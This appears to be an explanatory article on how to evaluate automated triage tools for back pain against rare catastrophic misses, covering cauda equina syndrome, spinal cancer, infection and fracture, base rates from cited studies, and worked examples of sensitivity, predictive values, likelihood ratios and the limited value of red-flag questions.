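# Evaluating automated triage against rare catastrophic misses: lessons from back pain

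## Back pain, its rare serious causes and automated triage

Back pain is among the most common complaints in medicine. It accounts for about 4% of visits to general practitioners in Britain and 2% of visits to emergency departments (Conte, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *Cauda Equina Syndrome*). Most episodes come from strained muscles, worn joints, a bulging disc or an irritated nerve, and ordinary treatment is enough. About one case in a hundred has a dangerous cause.

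Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who should provide it. Nurses and doctors used to do all of it, but software now does a growing share. The patient answers questions on a phone or a website, and the program gives advice ranging from calling an ambulance to resting at home. Its worst error is to reassure someone who has one of the rare dangerous conditions.

### What a first contact decides

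Whoever first assesses a patient with back pain must decide how soon the patient needs further assessment, but rarely has to identify the exact cause that day. *Cauda equina syndrome and severe lumbar-sacral radiculopathy in general practice* (Stuart, Burnett and Webster, 2025) gives Australian family doctors a list with three levels of urgency. Weakness in both legs, altered feeling that reaches the groin, or any suspicion that the bladder is not emptying calls for emergency referral. Pain running below both knees without those signs, or leg pain that tablets cannot control, calls for assessment within 24 hours. Pain that stays in the lower back does not call for urgent assessment.

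*International framework for red flags for potential serious spinal pathologies* (Finucane, Downie and colleagues, 2020), written for physiotherapists, divides the bottom level in two. Some patients simply start treatment. Others start treatment while the clinician watches them closely and tells them which symptoms to look out for, what to do if those appear, and how soon. Much of the arrangement's safety depends on that second group, because a serious cause can look harmless on the first day.

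### The four serious causes

Finucane and colleagues single out four conditions: cauda equina syndrome, cancer, infection and fracture. They differ greatly in how fast they do harm.

Cauda equina syndrome is the fastest-moving of the rare serious causes of back pain. The cauda equina is a bundle of nerve roots below the end of the spinal cord that serves the legs, bladder, bowel and genitals. When something presses on these nerves, most often a slipped disc, the pressure reduces their blood supply, and damaged nerves regenerate poorly. Surgery to relieve the pressure is more likely to preserve remaining function than to restore lost function. Untreated patients can end up with permanent incontinence, loss of sexual function or paralysed legs. Conte and colleagues report that British guidance therefore asks for a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan within four hours of the request and surgery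 within 24 hours of the scan. The new guidance has dropped the severity grades doctors once used to decide who could wait, partly because nobody can predict how quickly a patient will move from one grade to the next. Older people with a narrowed spinal canal may develop a slower form, with symptoms that come and go.

Cancer in the spine has usually spread from elsewhere, most often the breast, prostate, lung, kidney or thyroid. Its pain can wax and wane, and may seem to respond to treatment for a while. It can cause paralysis if the tumour, or a vertebra it has weakened, presses on the spinal cord. There are often weeks in which to prevent this. According to *Diagnosis and management of patients at risk of or with metastatic spinal cord compression*, a summary of older English guidance, patients often have spinal pain for three months before paralysis, yet almost half cannot walk by the time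 of diagnosis. The current guideline, *Spinal metastases and metastatic spinal cord compression* (2023), from NICE, England's national guideline body, calls for an MRI scan within 24 hours if doctors suspect that the cord is under pressure, and within a week if they suspect only that cancer has reached the spine. Stuart and colleagues are stricter, and list back pain with a history of cancer that has spread as a reason for emergency referral. A triage system that arranged a scan for such a patient in five days could therefore meet the NICE guideline but not Stuart and colleagues' standard.

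Infection of the vertebrae or discs can paralyse or kill. It tends to worsen steadily, but people can stay fairly well until a late stage, and only about half report a fever. Finucane and colleagues add that the condition is so rare in rich countries that clinicians often fail to think of it and diagnose it late.

Fracture is the most common of the four and usually the least urgent. It typically happens in bone thinned by age or long-term steroid treatment, after a minor fall or lifting something heavy. As many as 70% of these fractures go undiagnosed. Most of the harm comes from later fractures, since a person who has had one is about five times as likely to have another in the spine and nearly three times as likely to break a hip.

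The same advice can therefore be safe or disastrous depending on the cause of the pain. Being told to see a doctor next week may do little harm to someone with a stable fracture, but someone with cauda equina syndrome may lose bladder function by waiting that long.

### Red-flag questions

A red flag is a symptom, sign or item of history that raises suspicion of a serious cause. Finucane and colleagues count 163 that various authors have proposed for the spine. Of these, 119 come from the patient's account and 44 from a physical examination. Software can ask about symptoms such as numbness, but it cannot examine the patient by testing a reflex or touching the skin with a pin.

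Some of the questions are about the patient's background, such as a history of cancer, long-term use of steroid tablets, injected drug use, previous fractures or early menopause. Others are about changes, such as unexplained weight loss, night pain so intense that the patient has to get up, or pain that began in one leg and has spread to the other. The framework's questions about cauda equina syndrome are more intimate, for example "Do you have normal sensation when you wipe after toileting?" Patients may not mention these symptoms, because they have no reason to connect a numb groin or a sluggish bladder with back pain. Finucane and colleagues advise clinicians to explain why they are asking.

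A positive answer often has a less serious explanation. Severe pain alone can stop people passing urine, opiate painkillers cause constipation, and erectile dysfunction has many causes. Few red flags are informative on their own, but Finucane and colleagues still consider them the best tools available for raising suspicion, provided they are used with a full history and examination.

### The kinds of automated triage

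The oldest kind of automated triage is a fixed tree of questions that clinicians have written in advance. In the largest example, England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its 111 telephone line on a system called NHS Pathways. The system supports the assessment of more than 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Staff without clinical training read out the questions. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, questions about immediate threats to life come first, each answer determines the next question, and a clinician can check the result or take over a call that becomes too complicated. The system sorts symptoms by urgency and does not attempt a diagnosis.

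The same tree is available on a website, where the patient works through it alone. The NHS tells users that the more questions they get, the less serious the problem is likely to be. It also tells them to choose the symptom that bothers them most, because the site can handle only one at a time. A person with agonising back pain and a slightly numb groin will presumably choose the back pain, and detecting the numbness then depends on whether that branch of the tree includes a question about it. The possible recommendations include an emergency department, a general practitioner, a pharmacist and self-care. The site offers some users a call from a nurse, but nobody can request one.

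Statistical models replace the handwritten branches with patterns learned from past patients' records. *Artificial intelligence to improve back pain outcomes*, a set of systematic reviews, includes a 2018 study that trained decision trees, and combinations of many trees, to judge whether people with low back pain could refer themselves for care. The inputs were mostly familiar red flags: age, injury, steroid use, weight loss and pain at night. Statistical models can also work without questioning the patient. In *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging of Patients*, Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues (2024) used the letters that accompany back-pain referrals.

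The newest kind of triage tool is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can hold an open conversation. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) explain that rule-based systems are consistent but cope badly with patients who do not fit the rules. They note that a language model can follow up on whatever the patient mentions, but can also give different answers to the same case on different runs. Some tools combine the two approaches, including one of the two that Heerschap and colleagues tested, which adds written rules to a language model. Some patients use a general chatbot instead of a purpose-built tool, although *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a 2026 test on back-pain cases, warns against relying on such models as independent triage tools.

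For all these kinds, it matters whether and when a clinician sees the result. Truong, Wrightson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Digital Health Tools Designed to Support the Triage of Musculoskeletal Conditions*, found 34 studies of digital tools for muscle, bone and joint problems, and in 19 of them patients used the tool on their own. When such a tool recommends rest at home, no second person can notice a mistake. Other services involve a clinician later. Lowe, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety, Efficiency, Cost, and Satisfaction Across a Musculoskeletal Pathway*, describe an NHS clinic where patients fill in a digital assessment, an administrator books an appointment of the urgency that the tool recommends, and the physiotherapist can read a summary beforehand. The physiotherapist can then check the tool's recommendation, but only at the appointment, after a patient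 whom the tool ranked too low has already waited.

### Two kinds of harm

Escalation is the system's decision to send a patient to urgent care or to a clinician for review. A miss is a patient with a serious cause of back pain whom the system does not escalate. A miss is catastrophic if it is followed by death or lasting harm that timely escalation could have prevented. The injuries are severe enough to lead to large negligence claims. Conte and colleagues put the claims against the NHS over late diagnosis and treatment of cauda equina syndrome at £186 million between 2008 and 2018.

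Escalating everyone would avoid misses, but unnecessary escalations also do harm. The patient spends a frightening day in hospital, and the hospital loses staff time and a scanner slot. If the hospital has no MRI at night, as is still the case in most British hospitals, an ambulance must take the patient to one that does. Heerschap and colleagues make the general point that under-triage (advice less urgent than the patient needs) delays treatment for the critically ill, while over-triage (advice more urgent than needed) diverts scarce resources and worsens crowding. Too many escalations can therefore delay scans for patients with cauda equina syndrome, for whom delay is most dangerous.

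Clinicians already lean heavily towards caution. About 8,000 people a year in England are suspected of having cauda equina syndrome, which affects one to three people in 100,000, according to *Pathway supports clinicians to diagnose and treat Cauda Equina Syndrome without delay*, from the NHS improvement programme GIRFT. Conte and colleagues report that emergency scanning confirms the diagnosis in only about 5% of cases, and they accept that burden in order to miss fewer cases. Automated systems face the same trade-off, but because software can apply it to millions of people, a small change in how readily a system escalates could send very large numbers of people to emergency departments.

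### How to measure accuracy

To define the usual measures, suppose that 10,000 people with back pain use a triage system and that 100 of them have a serious cause, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that a reliable method, such as scans and a year of follow-up, later identifies those 100.

| | Serious cause | No serious cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 |
| Not escalated | 10 | 7,920 | 7,930 |
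| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system escalates, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are the misses. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not escalate, here 7,920 of 9,900, or 80%.

Predictive values measure how often the system's decisions are right. Of the 2,070 people whom the system escalated, 90 had a serious cause, so the positive predictive value is 4.3%. This is low, but close to the 5% that doctors achieve with emergency scans for cauda equina syndrome. Of the 7,930 people it did not escalate, 7,920 had no serious cause, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%. Both figures depend on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had a serious cause, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 900 correct escalations and 1,800 unnecessary ones, and the positive predictive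 value would rise to 33%.

A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition. For an escalation, it is the share of ill patients the system escalates divided by the share of well patients it escalates, or 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5. Before the assessment, the odds of a serious cause are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. An escalation raises them to 4.5 to 99, or 1 to 22, which is the 4.3% probability calculated earlier. For a patient the system does not escalate, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, and the odds fall to 1 to 792. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Urinary retention, with the 25% sensitivity and 72% specificity that Stuart and colleagues cite, has a ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.9, so a bare yes-or-no answer about it barely changes the odds.

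A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a measured figure. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. For a proportion p measured in n patients, a simple version is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For sensitivity, p is 0.90 and n is 100, because only patients with a serious cause count. The square root is 0.03, so the interval runs from 84% to 96%. For specificity, p is 0.80 and n is 9,900, so the interval runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. The test of 10,000 people therefore measured specificity to within one percentage point, but sensitivity only to within six.

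Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, does not show how many serious cases the program missed. Here it is (90 + 7,920) ÷ 10,000, or 80.1%. A program that reassured every user would miss every serious case, yet its accuracy and negative predictive value would both be 99%.

Testers will therefore see the most important error least often. Only ten misses occur among 10,000 patients, and a smaller test may contain none. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, about ten would have a serious cause, and a system that misses one in ten such cases would have about a 35% chance of missing none of them (0.9^10). Its makers could then truthfully report a sensitivity of 100%. Misses are even harder to detect for cauda equina syndrome, the cause that leaves the least time to act. Finucane and colleagues cite one estimate that it accounts for 0.04% of back pain in primary care, or four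 people in 10,000. If the system also misses one in ten of these cases, a test of 10,000 patients would record no missed case of the syndrome about two times in three.

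## Defining the miss and finding how often it can occur

Before collecting any cases, evaluators of a triage system have to write down what will count as a miss. They need to specify the condition the system should catch, the advice that counts as failing to catch it, how soon after the assessment the diagnosis must appear, and which patients the denominator includes. Each choice can change the reported miss rate several-fold for the same system.

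### The condition and the advice

Cauda equina syndrome, the most urgent target, has no agreed definition. The systematic review *Definition and surgical timing in cauda equina syndrome* collected 110 studies, of which only 16 used an established definition. Stuart and colleagues note that even specialists agree poorly on what the syndrome is.

In *Demographics of Cauda Equina Syndrome*, Woodfield, Lammy and colleagues (2022) looked for a year's cases at every Scottish hospital that performs emergency spinal surgery. They found 149 caused by worn or slipped discs, or 3.4 per 100,000 adults. These patients had compressed nerves on a scan, surgeons had offered them an operation, and they had at least one typical symptom, such as numbness around the anus, bladder trouble or pain down both legs. A narrower definition that counts only the patients who needed a catheter reduces the total to 50,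 or 1.1 per 100,000.

The number of cases also depends on how much compression a scan must show. Wood, Dunstan and colleagues (2024), in *Can clinical presentation predict radiologically confirmed cauda equina syndrome*, reviewed 530 people who had an MRI scan at one English hospital because doctors suspected the syndrome. Radiologists reported compression of the cauda equina in 60 of them (11.3%). Two surgeons then counted only the scans on which a slipped disc filled at least three quarters of the spinal canal, and found 24 (4.5%). The definition also changes the measured sensitivity of a red-flag question. Pain in both legs affected 40 of the 60 patients and 18 of the 24, so its sensitivity is 67% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

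A wide definition is the better main target for triage. A patient with a numb groin and a bladder that still works has the most to gain from prompt surgery, but under the catheter definition a system could reassure that patient without it counting as a miss. However, the wide definition includes some cases that never lead to an emergency operation, such as 17 of Wood and colleagues' 60 cases. Testers can report the narrow count alongside the wide one.

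An evaluation needs an equally exact rule for which advice counts as a miss, because most tools offer several levels of urgency. Suppose that 100 people with cauda equina syndrome use a tool. It sends 70 to an emergency department and tells 15 to see a doctor within 24 hours, 10 to book an appointment that week and 5 to rest at home. The tool missed 5% if only the advice to rest counts as a miss, 15% if the appointment that week also counts, and 30% if anything short of emergency referral counts.

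The strictest rule suits this syndrome but not a stable fracture, so a single cut-off for all four serious causes will be too lax for one or too strict for another. A better rule sets a maximum wait for each condition and counts advice as an escalation only if it would get the patient seen within that time.

### How long to wait for the diagnosis

Doctors often fail to find a serious cause on the day a patient first seeks help, so a test that checks only that day's diagnoses will overlook most of the misses. Rhon, Parsons and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence on this in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses associated with care seeking*. They studied 1,214,604 adults with low back pain in the US Military Health System, which covers serving and retired personnel and their families. The patients were aged 18 to 65, first sought care at a military hospital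 or clinic between 2015 and 2019, and had no back-pain diagnosis in the preceding six months. The researchers searched the next 90 days of records for diagnosis codes, the standard labels clinicians enter for each condition.

| Condition | Patients | Per 100,000 | Diagnosed on the first day | Median days to diagnosis (middle half of patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | 187 | 15 | 32 (17%) | 18 (2 to 42) |
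| Infection, excluding urinary | 114 | 9 | 15 (13%) | 23 (8 to 50) |
| Vertebral fracture | 2,809 | 231 | 1,393 (about half) | 1 (0 to 19) |
| Cancer, including some outside the spine | 5,532 | 455 | 614 (11%) | 31 (10 to 60) |

One sentence in the paper gives the share of patients with a fracture as 0.02%, but 2,809 patients are 0.23% of the cohort, as in the paper's table. For every condition except the syndrome, the counts by day and clinic add up to slightly more than the total, so the first-day shares are approximate.

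Only 32 of the 187 patients with cauda equina syndrome got the diagnosis on the first day. An evaluation that counted only first-day diagnoses would put the base rate at 2.6 per 100,000 instead of 15. It could also greatly overstate the system's sensitivity. A tool that caught those 32 patients and reassured the other 155 would have a sensitivity of 100% by the one-day count and 17% by the 90-day count.

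A long window has the opposite problem, because some of the 155 may have had undamaged nerves at the first visit. A disc can slip further a week later, and no question on the first day could have revealed that. Trager, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Association between chiropractic spinal manipulation and cauda equina syndrome in adults*, cite a review of legal claims in which only 27% of patients had lost bladder or bowel control when they first sought help. Rhon and colleagues had no record of symptoms, so they could not separate late diagnoses from late onsets. The delays they measured also include any time patients spent waiting for a scan.

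Testers who can read the notes should sort late cases by whether any warning symptom was already present at the assessment, and report the two groups separately. If they cannot read the notes, a 90-day window is defensible for cauda equina syndrome. Trager and colleagues chose it because an earlier study found a median time to diagnosis of 11 days and a maximum of 90. That window is probably too short for cancer, since a quarter of the military patients with cancer waited 60 days or more for a diagnosis and the study did not look past 90 days. Rhon and colleagues say the best window length is unknown and likely to differ between conditions.

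### Whom to count

If a system had assessed the whole military cohort and caught 90% of the cases of cauda equina syndrome, it would have missed about 19 people. That is 10% of the patients with the syndrome, but 1.6 of every 100,000 patients with back pain.

The share of ill patients missed measures how well the system recognises the condition, while the share of all patients missed measures how much harm to expect from using it. A company that published only the second figure could make almost any system look safe, because even a system that missed all 187 cases would miss only 15 people in 100,000. The second figure also falls when more healthy people use the tool. If an advertising campaign doubled the number of users by attracting people with mild stiffness, misses per user would halve, but the same number of people would come to harm.

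Published rates for the condition itself use different denominators too. Woodfield and colleagues reported 3.4 cases a year per 100,000 Scottish adults, most of whom never sought care for back pain. Wood and colleagues found the syndrome in 11.3% of people whom doctors already suspected of having it. Evaluating a triage system requires the rate among people who use it for back pain, and neither figure describes them.

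### Why estimates of the base rate differ

Other studies of patients with back pain mostly give higher rates than the military cohort. Stuart and colleagues put cauda equina syndrome at 0.08% of back-pain and nerve-pain visits in primary care, twice the 0.04% that Finucane and colleagues cite. For fracture and cancer, the widest comparison is *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture in patients* (Downie, Williams and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review of 14 studies. *Low Back Pain in the Emergency Department* (Galliker, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) did not pool figures but gave the range across 22 emergency-department studies. The table converts all the figures to cases per 100,000 patients with back pain.

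| Condition | Military, emergency and urgent care | Military, other clinics | Primary care, other studies | Emergency departments, other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | 45 | 12 | 40 to 80 | 100 to 1,900 (includes spinal cord compression) |
| Spinal infection | 33 | 7 | 10 | 0 to 1,900 |
| Vertebral fracture | 630 | 190 | 3,600 (median) | 0 to 7,200 |
| Cancer | 490 | 450 | 200 (median) | 0 to 2,100 |

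The rates vary partly because each kind of clinic sees different patients. In the military cohort, after adjustment for age, sex and active service, the odds of a diagnosis of cauda equina syndrome were 3.5 times as high for patients who started in emergency or urgent care. Referral can select patients much more strongly. In one study included by Galliker and colleagues, 15.5% of patients referred to an orthopaedic team had compression of the spinal cord or cauda equina. In Downie and colleagues' review, the median proportion of patients with a fracture was 3.6% in primary care and 6.5% in hospital settings.

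Age explains only part of the difference in rates of cauda equina syndrome between the military patients and older groups. Trager and colleagues followed two groups of 67,220 patients at American academic health centres and found the syndrome within 90 days in 0.07% of one group and 0.11% of the other, about five and seven times the military rate. Their patients were 51 years old on average, and the military patients were 35. But Rhon and colleagues found that the odds of the syndrome rose by only 2.4% with each year of age, which over 16 years makes a factor of about 1.5. In Scotland the syndrome was most common between 30 and 49. Trager and colleagues' patients had all reached a chiropractor or physiotherapist, so many had presumably been in pain for some time, whereas the military cohort contained only new episodes. Age matters more for fracture, since the military cohort excluded everyone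 over 65.

The figures also depend on how researchers find cases. Diagnosis codes are unreliable for cauda equina syndrome. In Woodfield and colleagues' study year, Scottish hospitals gave the code to 388 people, of whom 295 did not meet the study's definition. The codes also identified only 93 of the 149 real cases. If American military records contained errors in the same proportions, the 187 coded cases would correspond to about 72 real ones, or 6 per 100,000. That correction is speculative, but such codes could clearly make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or three.

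Estimates of how often fractures occur can be wrong for different reasons. Galliker and colleagues warn that studies which work backwards from scans overestimate serious conditions, because scans show abnormalities unrelated to the patient's pain. Downie and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern about study quality. The median for fracture in primary care was 3.6%, but they used 1% in their calculations, based on the more rigorous studies. For cancer they used 0.5%. The military figure is probably too low, because an undiagnosed fracture has no code, and most fractures of this kind go undiagnosed.

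Differences in definition account for more of the gap. The highest figure for cauda equina syndrome in emergency settings, 1.9%, comes from a study that also counted patients with a weak leg from a trapped nerve. Studies in the same review that counted only the syndrome found 0.3% to 0.5%.

Chance also makes the rate uncertain. The Sydney cohort that the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center summarises had one case of cauda equina syndrome among 1,172 patients, or 0.085%, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 475 per 100,000. Trager and colleagues mention a study of 7,221 people who went to chiropractors with new back pain, none of whom had the syndrome. At 80 per 100,000 we would expect about six cases, and at the military rate about one. Finding none favours the lower figure for new episodes, unless people with numbness or bladder trouble avoid chiropractors, which seems plausible.

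The military cohort has further limits as a source of base rates. Its cancer count includes tumours of the bladder, bowel, cervix, ovary and kidney, which can cause back pain without affecting the spine. Many of the patients had one of the diagnoses before they sought help for back pain. A triage system can find out about a known cancer by asking, so counting these patients inflates the number of hidden cases. The records also cannot show whether the condition caused the pain or coincided with it.

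No published rate will fit a new system exactly, but 15 to 80 cases of cauda equina syndrome per 100,000 people who contact a service with new back pain is a reasonable starting range. Testers should run their calculations at both ends. They should not infer the rate from what users report. In an online survey that Rhon and colleagues cite, 68% of people with back pain reported at least one red flag, whereas 2.9% of the military cohort received any of the diagnoses on the researchers' list, even with urinary infections and kidney stones included.

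### From base rate to misses

The number of misses to expect follows from the base rate and the sensitivity. Let N people use the system, let b be the base rate and let s be the sensitivity. Then N × b users have the condition. The system escalates s × N × b of them and misses the remaining N × b × (1 − s). Dividing by N and multiplying by 100,000 gives

misses per 100,000 users = b × (1 − s) × 100,000.

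With a base rate of 0.08% and a sensitivity of 90%, this is 0.0008 × 0.10 × 100,000, or 8 misses.

| Base rate per 100,000 | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (cauda equina syndrome, military cohort) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 80 (cauda equina syndrome, primary care) | 16 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 231 (fracture, military cohort) | 46 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 (fracture, Downie and colleagues' working figure) | 200 | 100 | 10 |

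A system with 80% sensitivity would miss 3 cases of cauda equina syndrome per 100,000 users if they resembled the military patients, while one with 90% sensitivity would miss 8 if its users resembled Stuart and colleagues' primary-care patients. Comparing services by their misses alone can therefore make the less sensitive one look better. The base rate is also uncertain, so a service that assesses a million people with back pain a year at 90% sensitivity could be expected to miss anywhere from 15 to 80 cases.

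Specificity does not appear in the formula, so a system can always reduce its misses by escalating more people. A miss rate means little unless it is reported with the share of healthy patients escalated. The formula also counts every miss, including patients who get worse, go to hospital anyway and recover, so it gives an upper limit on catastrophic misses.

Testers need to do the calculation separately for each condition. In the military cohort, 3,110 diagnoses were fractures, spinal infections or cauda equina syndrome, and 2,809 of those were fractures. If each diagnosis belonged to a different patient, a system that recognised every fracture but missed every infection and every case of cauda equina syndrome would have a combined sensitivity of 90%, even though delay is most dangerous for the patients it missed.

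### Why high accuracy proves little

Overall accuracy is even more misleading when the condition is rarer than the 1% in the earlier example. A program that told all 1,214,604 military patients to rest at home would miss all 187 cases of cauda equina syndrome, but it would be right about the other 1,214,417 patients, so its accuracy would be 99.98%. Even at the higher rate of 0.08%, its accuracy would be 99.92%. A system with the 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity of the earlier example would catch 168 of the 187 cases, but its accuracy would be only about 80% because it would also escalate some 243,000 people without the syndrome.

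Negative predictive value at least ranks the useful system above the program that never escalates. But the values are 99.998% and 99.985%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise both as "over 99.9%". The difference is easier to see when testers count the ill patients among every 100,000 reassured, which gives 2 for the useful system and 15 for the program. A negative predictive value is therefore informative only when compared with the value that a program with no ability would achieve, which is 1 minus the base rate.

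## How well red-flag questions detect serious causes

The number of misses depends on the base rate and the system's sensitivity. For back pain, sensitivity depends largely on red-flag questions, because a program that cannot examine the patient has little other information. Researchers have compared answers to these questions with later diagnoses since the 1980s. They have found a handful of questions where a "yes" makes a serious cause much more likely, but very few that make one much less likely when the patient answers "no".

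### Red flags in ordinary practice

The Sydney cohort that supplied one of the base-rate estimates for cauda equina syndrome is also the most direct test of red flags in primary care. For *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009), Henschke, Maher and colleagues recruited 1,172 consecutive patients with a new episode of back pain. At the first consultation, the clinician recorded answers to 25 red-flag questions and then gave an initial diagnosis. The reference standard was 12 months of follow-up, plus a specialist's review of a random sample. Eleven patients (0.9%) had a serious cause, eight of them a fracture.

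Red flags were far more common than serious disease. About 942 patients (80.4%) had at least one, and the typical patient had two. The table compares the clinicians' initial diagnoses with a rule that escalates every patient who has a red flag.

| Rule | Patients escalated | Serious cases found (of 11) | Unnecessary escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any red flag | 942 | at most 11 | at least 931 |
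| Clinician diagnosed a serious cause | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Even if all 11 serious cases had a red flag, the any-flag rule would send about 85 people for unnecessary urgent assessment for each case it found. Its specificity would be about 20%, and the odds of a serious cause would be at most 1.25 times as high among escalated patients as among all patients. Some guidelines have told clinicians to order a scan or X-ray for any single red flag, which Downie and colleagues call unwise.

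The clinicians had the same 25 answers and raised only six false alarms, but they missed six of the 11 cases.

Of the fracture flags that guidelines recommended, only age over 70, significant trauma and prolonged use of steroids were informative in Sydney. Henschke and colleagues added female sex to these and built a four-item score with an area under the curve of 0.834. This means that a randomly chosen patient with a fracture would score higher than one without a fracture about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.654 to 1.014, and the upper end is impossible because the area cannot exceed 1. Eight fractures are too few for the usual formula to work properly.

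### Which answers raise the risk

Downie and colleagues' review covers 53 red flags, 29 for fracture and 24 for cancer. Only 13 had data from more than one study. The studies differed too much to pool, so for each flag the reviewers used each study separately to calculate how likely the disease is in a patient who has the flag. They started from their working base rate for the setting, given earlier. These are the flags that raised the probability most, with three weak cancer flags for comparison.

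| Red flag | Condition | Probability before | Probability with the flag (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe trauma | Fracture | 1% | 11% (8% to 16%) |
| Prolonged steroid use | Fracture | 1% | 33% (10% to 67%) |
| Bruise or graze | Fracture | 5% | 62% (49% to 74%) |
| Any three of: female, over 70, severe trauma, prolonged steroid use | Fracture | 1% | 90% (34% to 99%) |
| History of cancer, primary care | Cancer | 0.5% | 7% (3% to 16%) |
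| History of cancer, emergency department | Cancer | 1.5% | 33% (22% to 46%) |
| Older age, weight loss, or no improvement after a month | Cancer | 0.5% or 1.5% | under 3% for each |

The 90% figure comes from only the eight Sydney fractures, and nobody had tested the rule on new patients when Downie and colleagues wrote.

Small changes in the wording of a red flag make a large difference to the estimated probability of fracture. In one study, patients with "prolonged" steroid use had a 33% probability of fracture. In another, where the flag was simply "corticosteroid use", the probability was 4%, with an interval from 0% to 44%. Results can differ even when the wording is identical. For age over 64, the probability was 2% in one study and 7% in another. A developer may well word a question in a way that no study has tested.

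Ten more years of research settled little. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, published *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* in 2023. The review also included 14 studies and could not pool their results. The likelihood ratio for trauma in primary care ranged from 1.9 to 12.9 between studies, and the ratio for steroid use from 4 to 48.5. The reviewers found that studies often did not define what dose or duration of steroid use counted. They picked out the same four flags as before (older age, trauma, steroid use, and bruises or grazes) and judged most of the others useless for screening.

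Many of the cancer flags have even weaker support. In *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines*, Verhagen, Downie and colleagues (2017) traced the origins of 13 flags recommended in 16 guidelines. The earliest source they found was a 1911 report of three women with spinal tumours, which may be where the night pain and previous cancer flags came from. For five of the 13, they found neither an origin nor any accuracy data. They judged only a history of cancer and a clinician's strong suspicion to be informative. Software can ask patients about the first, but the second requires a clinician's judgement.

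A history of cancer is a useful warning, but the share of back pain patients with cancer who have such a history varies widely between studies. In the studies Verhagen and colleagues collected, it was 4 of 13 at an American walk-in clinic, 1 of 5 among patients referred for MRI, and 7 of 7 in an emergency department. In Sydney, 46 patients had a history of cancer, and none was diagnosed with cancer during the year.

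### What a "no" is worth

A triage system reassures people mainly because they answer no to its questions, but 6 of the 13 patients with cancer at the American walk-in clinic had no specific signs or symptoms. The largest study of the problem, *Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red* (Premkumar and colleagues, 2018), reviewed 9,940 patients at a university spine centre. It resembles automated triage more closely than most studies do, because the patients filled in a questionnaire themselves. The researchers then searched the medical records for the four serious causes and checked the diagnoses against imaging reports. Of the patients with spinal cancer, 64% had none of the red flags associated with it.

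That 64% figure depends on which red flags count. *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) lists the same study's results flag by flag. Of the cancer patients, 32% had a history of cancer, 8.2% had unexplained weight loss, and 2.5% had both. So about 38% had at least one of the two and 62% had neither, which is close to the published 64%. Age over 50 cannot have been on the list of associated flags, because 72% of the cancer patients were over 50. Adding it would have caught far more of them, but would also have flagged 67% of the patients without cancer.

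Bayes' rule shows how much an answer should change the estimate of a patient's risk. It divides the number of ill people who give an answer by the number of all people who give it. With b for the base rate and s for the sensitivity, as before, and c for the specificity,

risk after a "yes" = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

risk after a "no" = b(1 − s) ÷ [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

At the spine centre, the question "Have you ever had cancer?" had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 95.6%. With Downie and colleagues' primary-care base rate of 0.5%, the risk after a "yes" is 0.0016 ÷ (0.0016 + 0.0438), or 3.5%. After a "no", it is 0.0034 ÷ (0.0034 + 0.9512), or 0.36%.

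In a service with 100,000 patients, 500 would have cancer. About 4,540 patients would answer "yes", including 160 with cancer. The other 95,460 would answer "no", including 340 with cancer. A "yes" therefore raises the risk of cancer from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 28, while a "no" lowers it to about 1 in 280.

The fall from 0.5% to 0.36% looks small partly because the starting risk is small, and even a perfect question could lower it by only half a percentage point. The number of missed cancers is more informative. Of the 500 cancers, 340 were in people who said "no", and a system that relied on this question alone would miss them all.

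Asking more questions helps only a little. For a patient who has never had cancer, has not lost weight, is under 50 and sleeps without pain, the likelihood ratios for those four answers in the spine-centre data are 0.71, 0.96, 0.87 and 1.07. If the answers are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.63, and the risk of cancer falls from 0.5% to 0.32%. Sleeping without pain slightly raises the estimated risk, because 55% of the cancer patients reported night pain, compared with 58% of the others. Guidelines often include the night-pain question, but it gave almost no information about cancer in these data.

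According to NEJM Journal Watch, a summary service for doctors, the spine centre's patients were 57 on average, and 8% eventually had a serious diagnosis, far more than in primary care. Accuracy can vary between settings, so the 0.63 may not hold exactly for people using a phone app. But the walk-in clinic's data on past cancer give a similar result for a "no", with a sensitivity of 31% and a ratio of about 0.7.

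Notarangelo and colleagues also concluded, from 70 publications on cancer and back pain, that red flags are more useful for raising suspicion of cancer than for ruling it out. Their evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because 30 of the publications were reports of one or a few patients and 23 were narrative reviews. They also list a sensitivity of 0% for several flags in the Sydney cohort, but by Verhagen and colleagues' count nobody in that cohort had cancer, so it could not be used to measure sensitivity to cancer.

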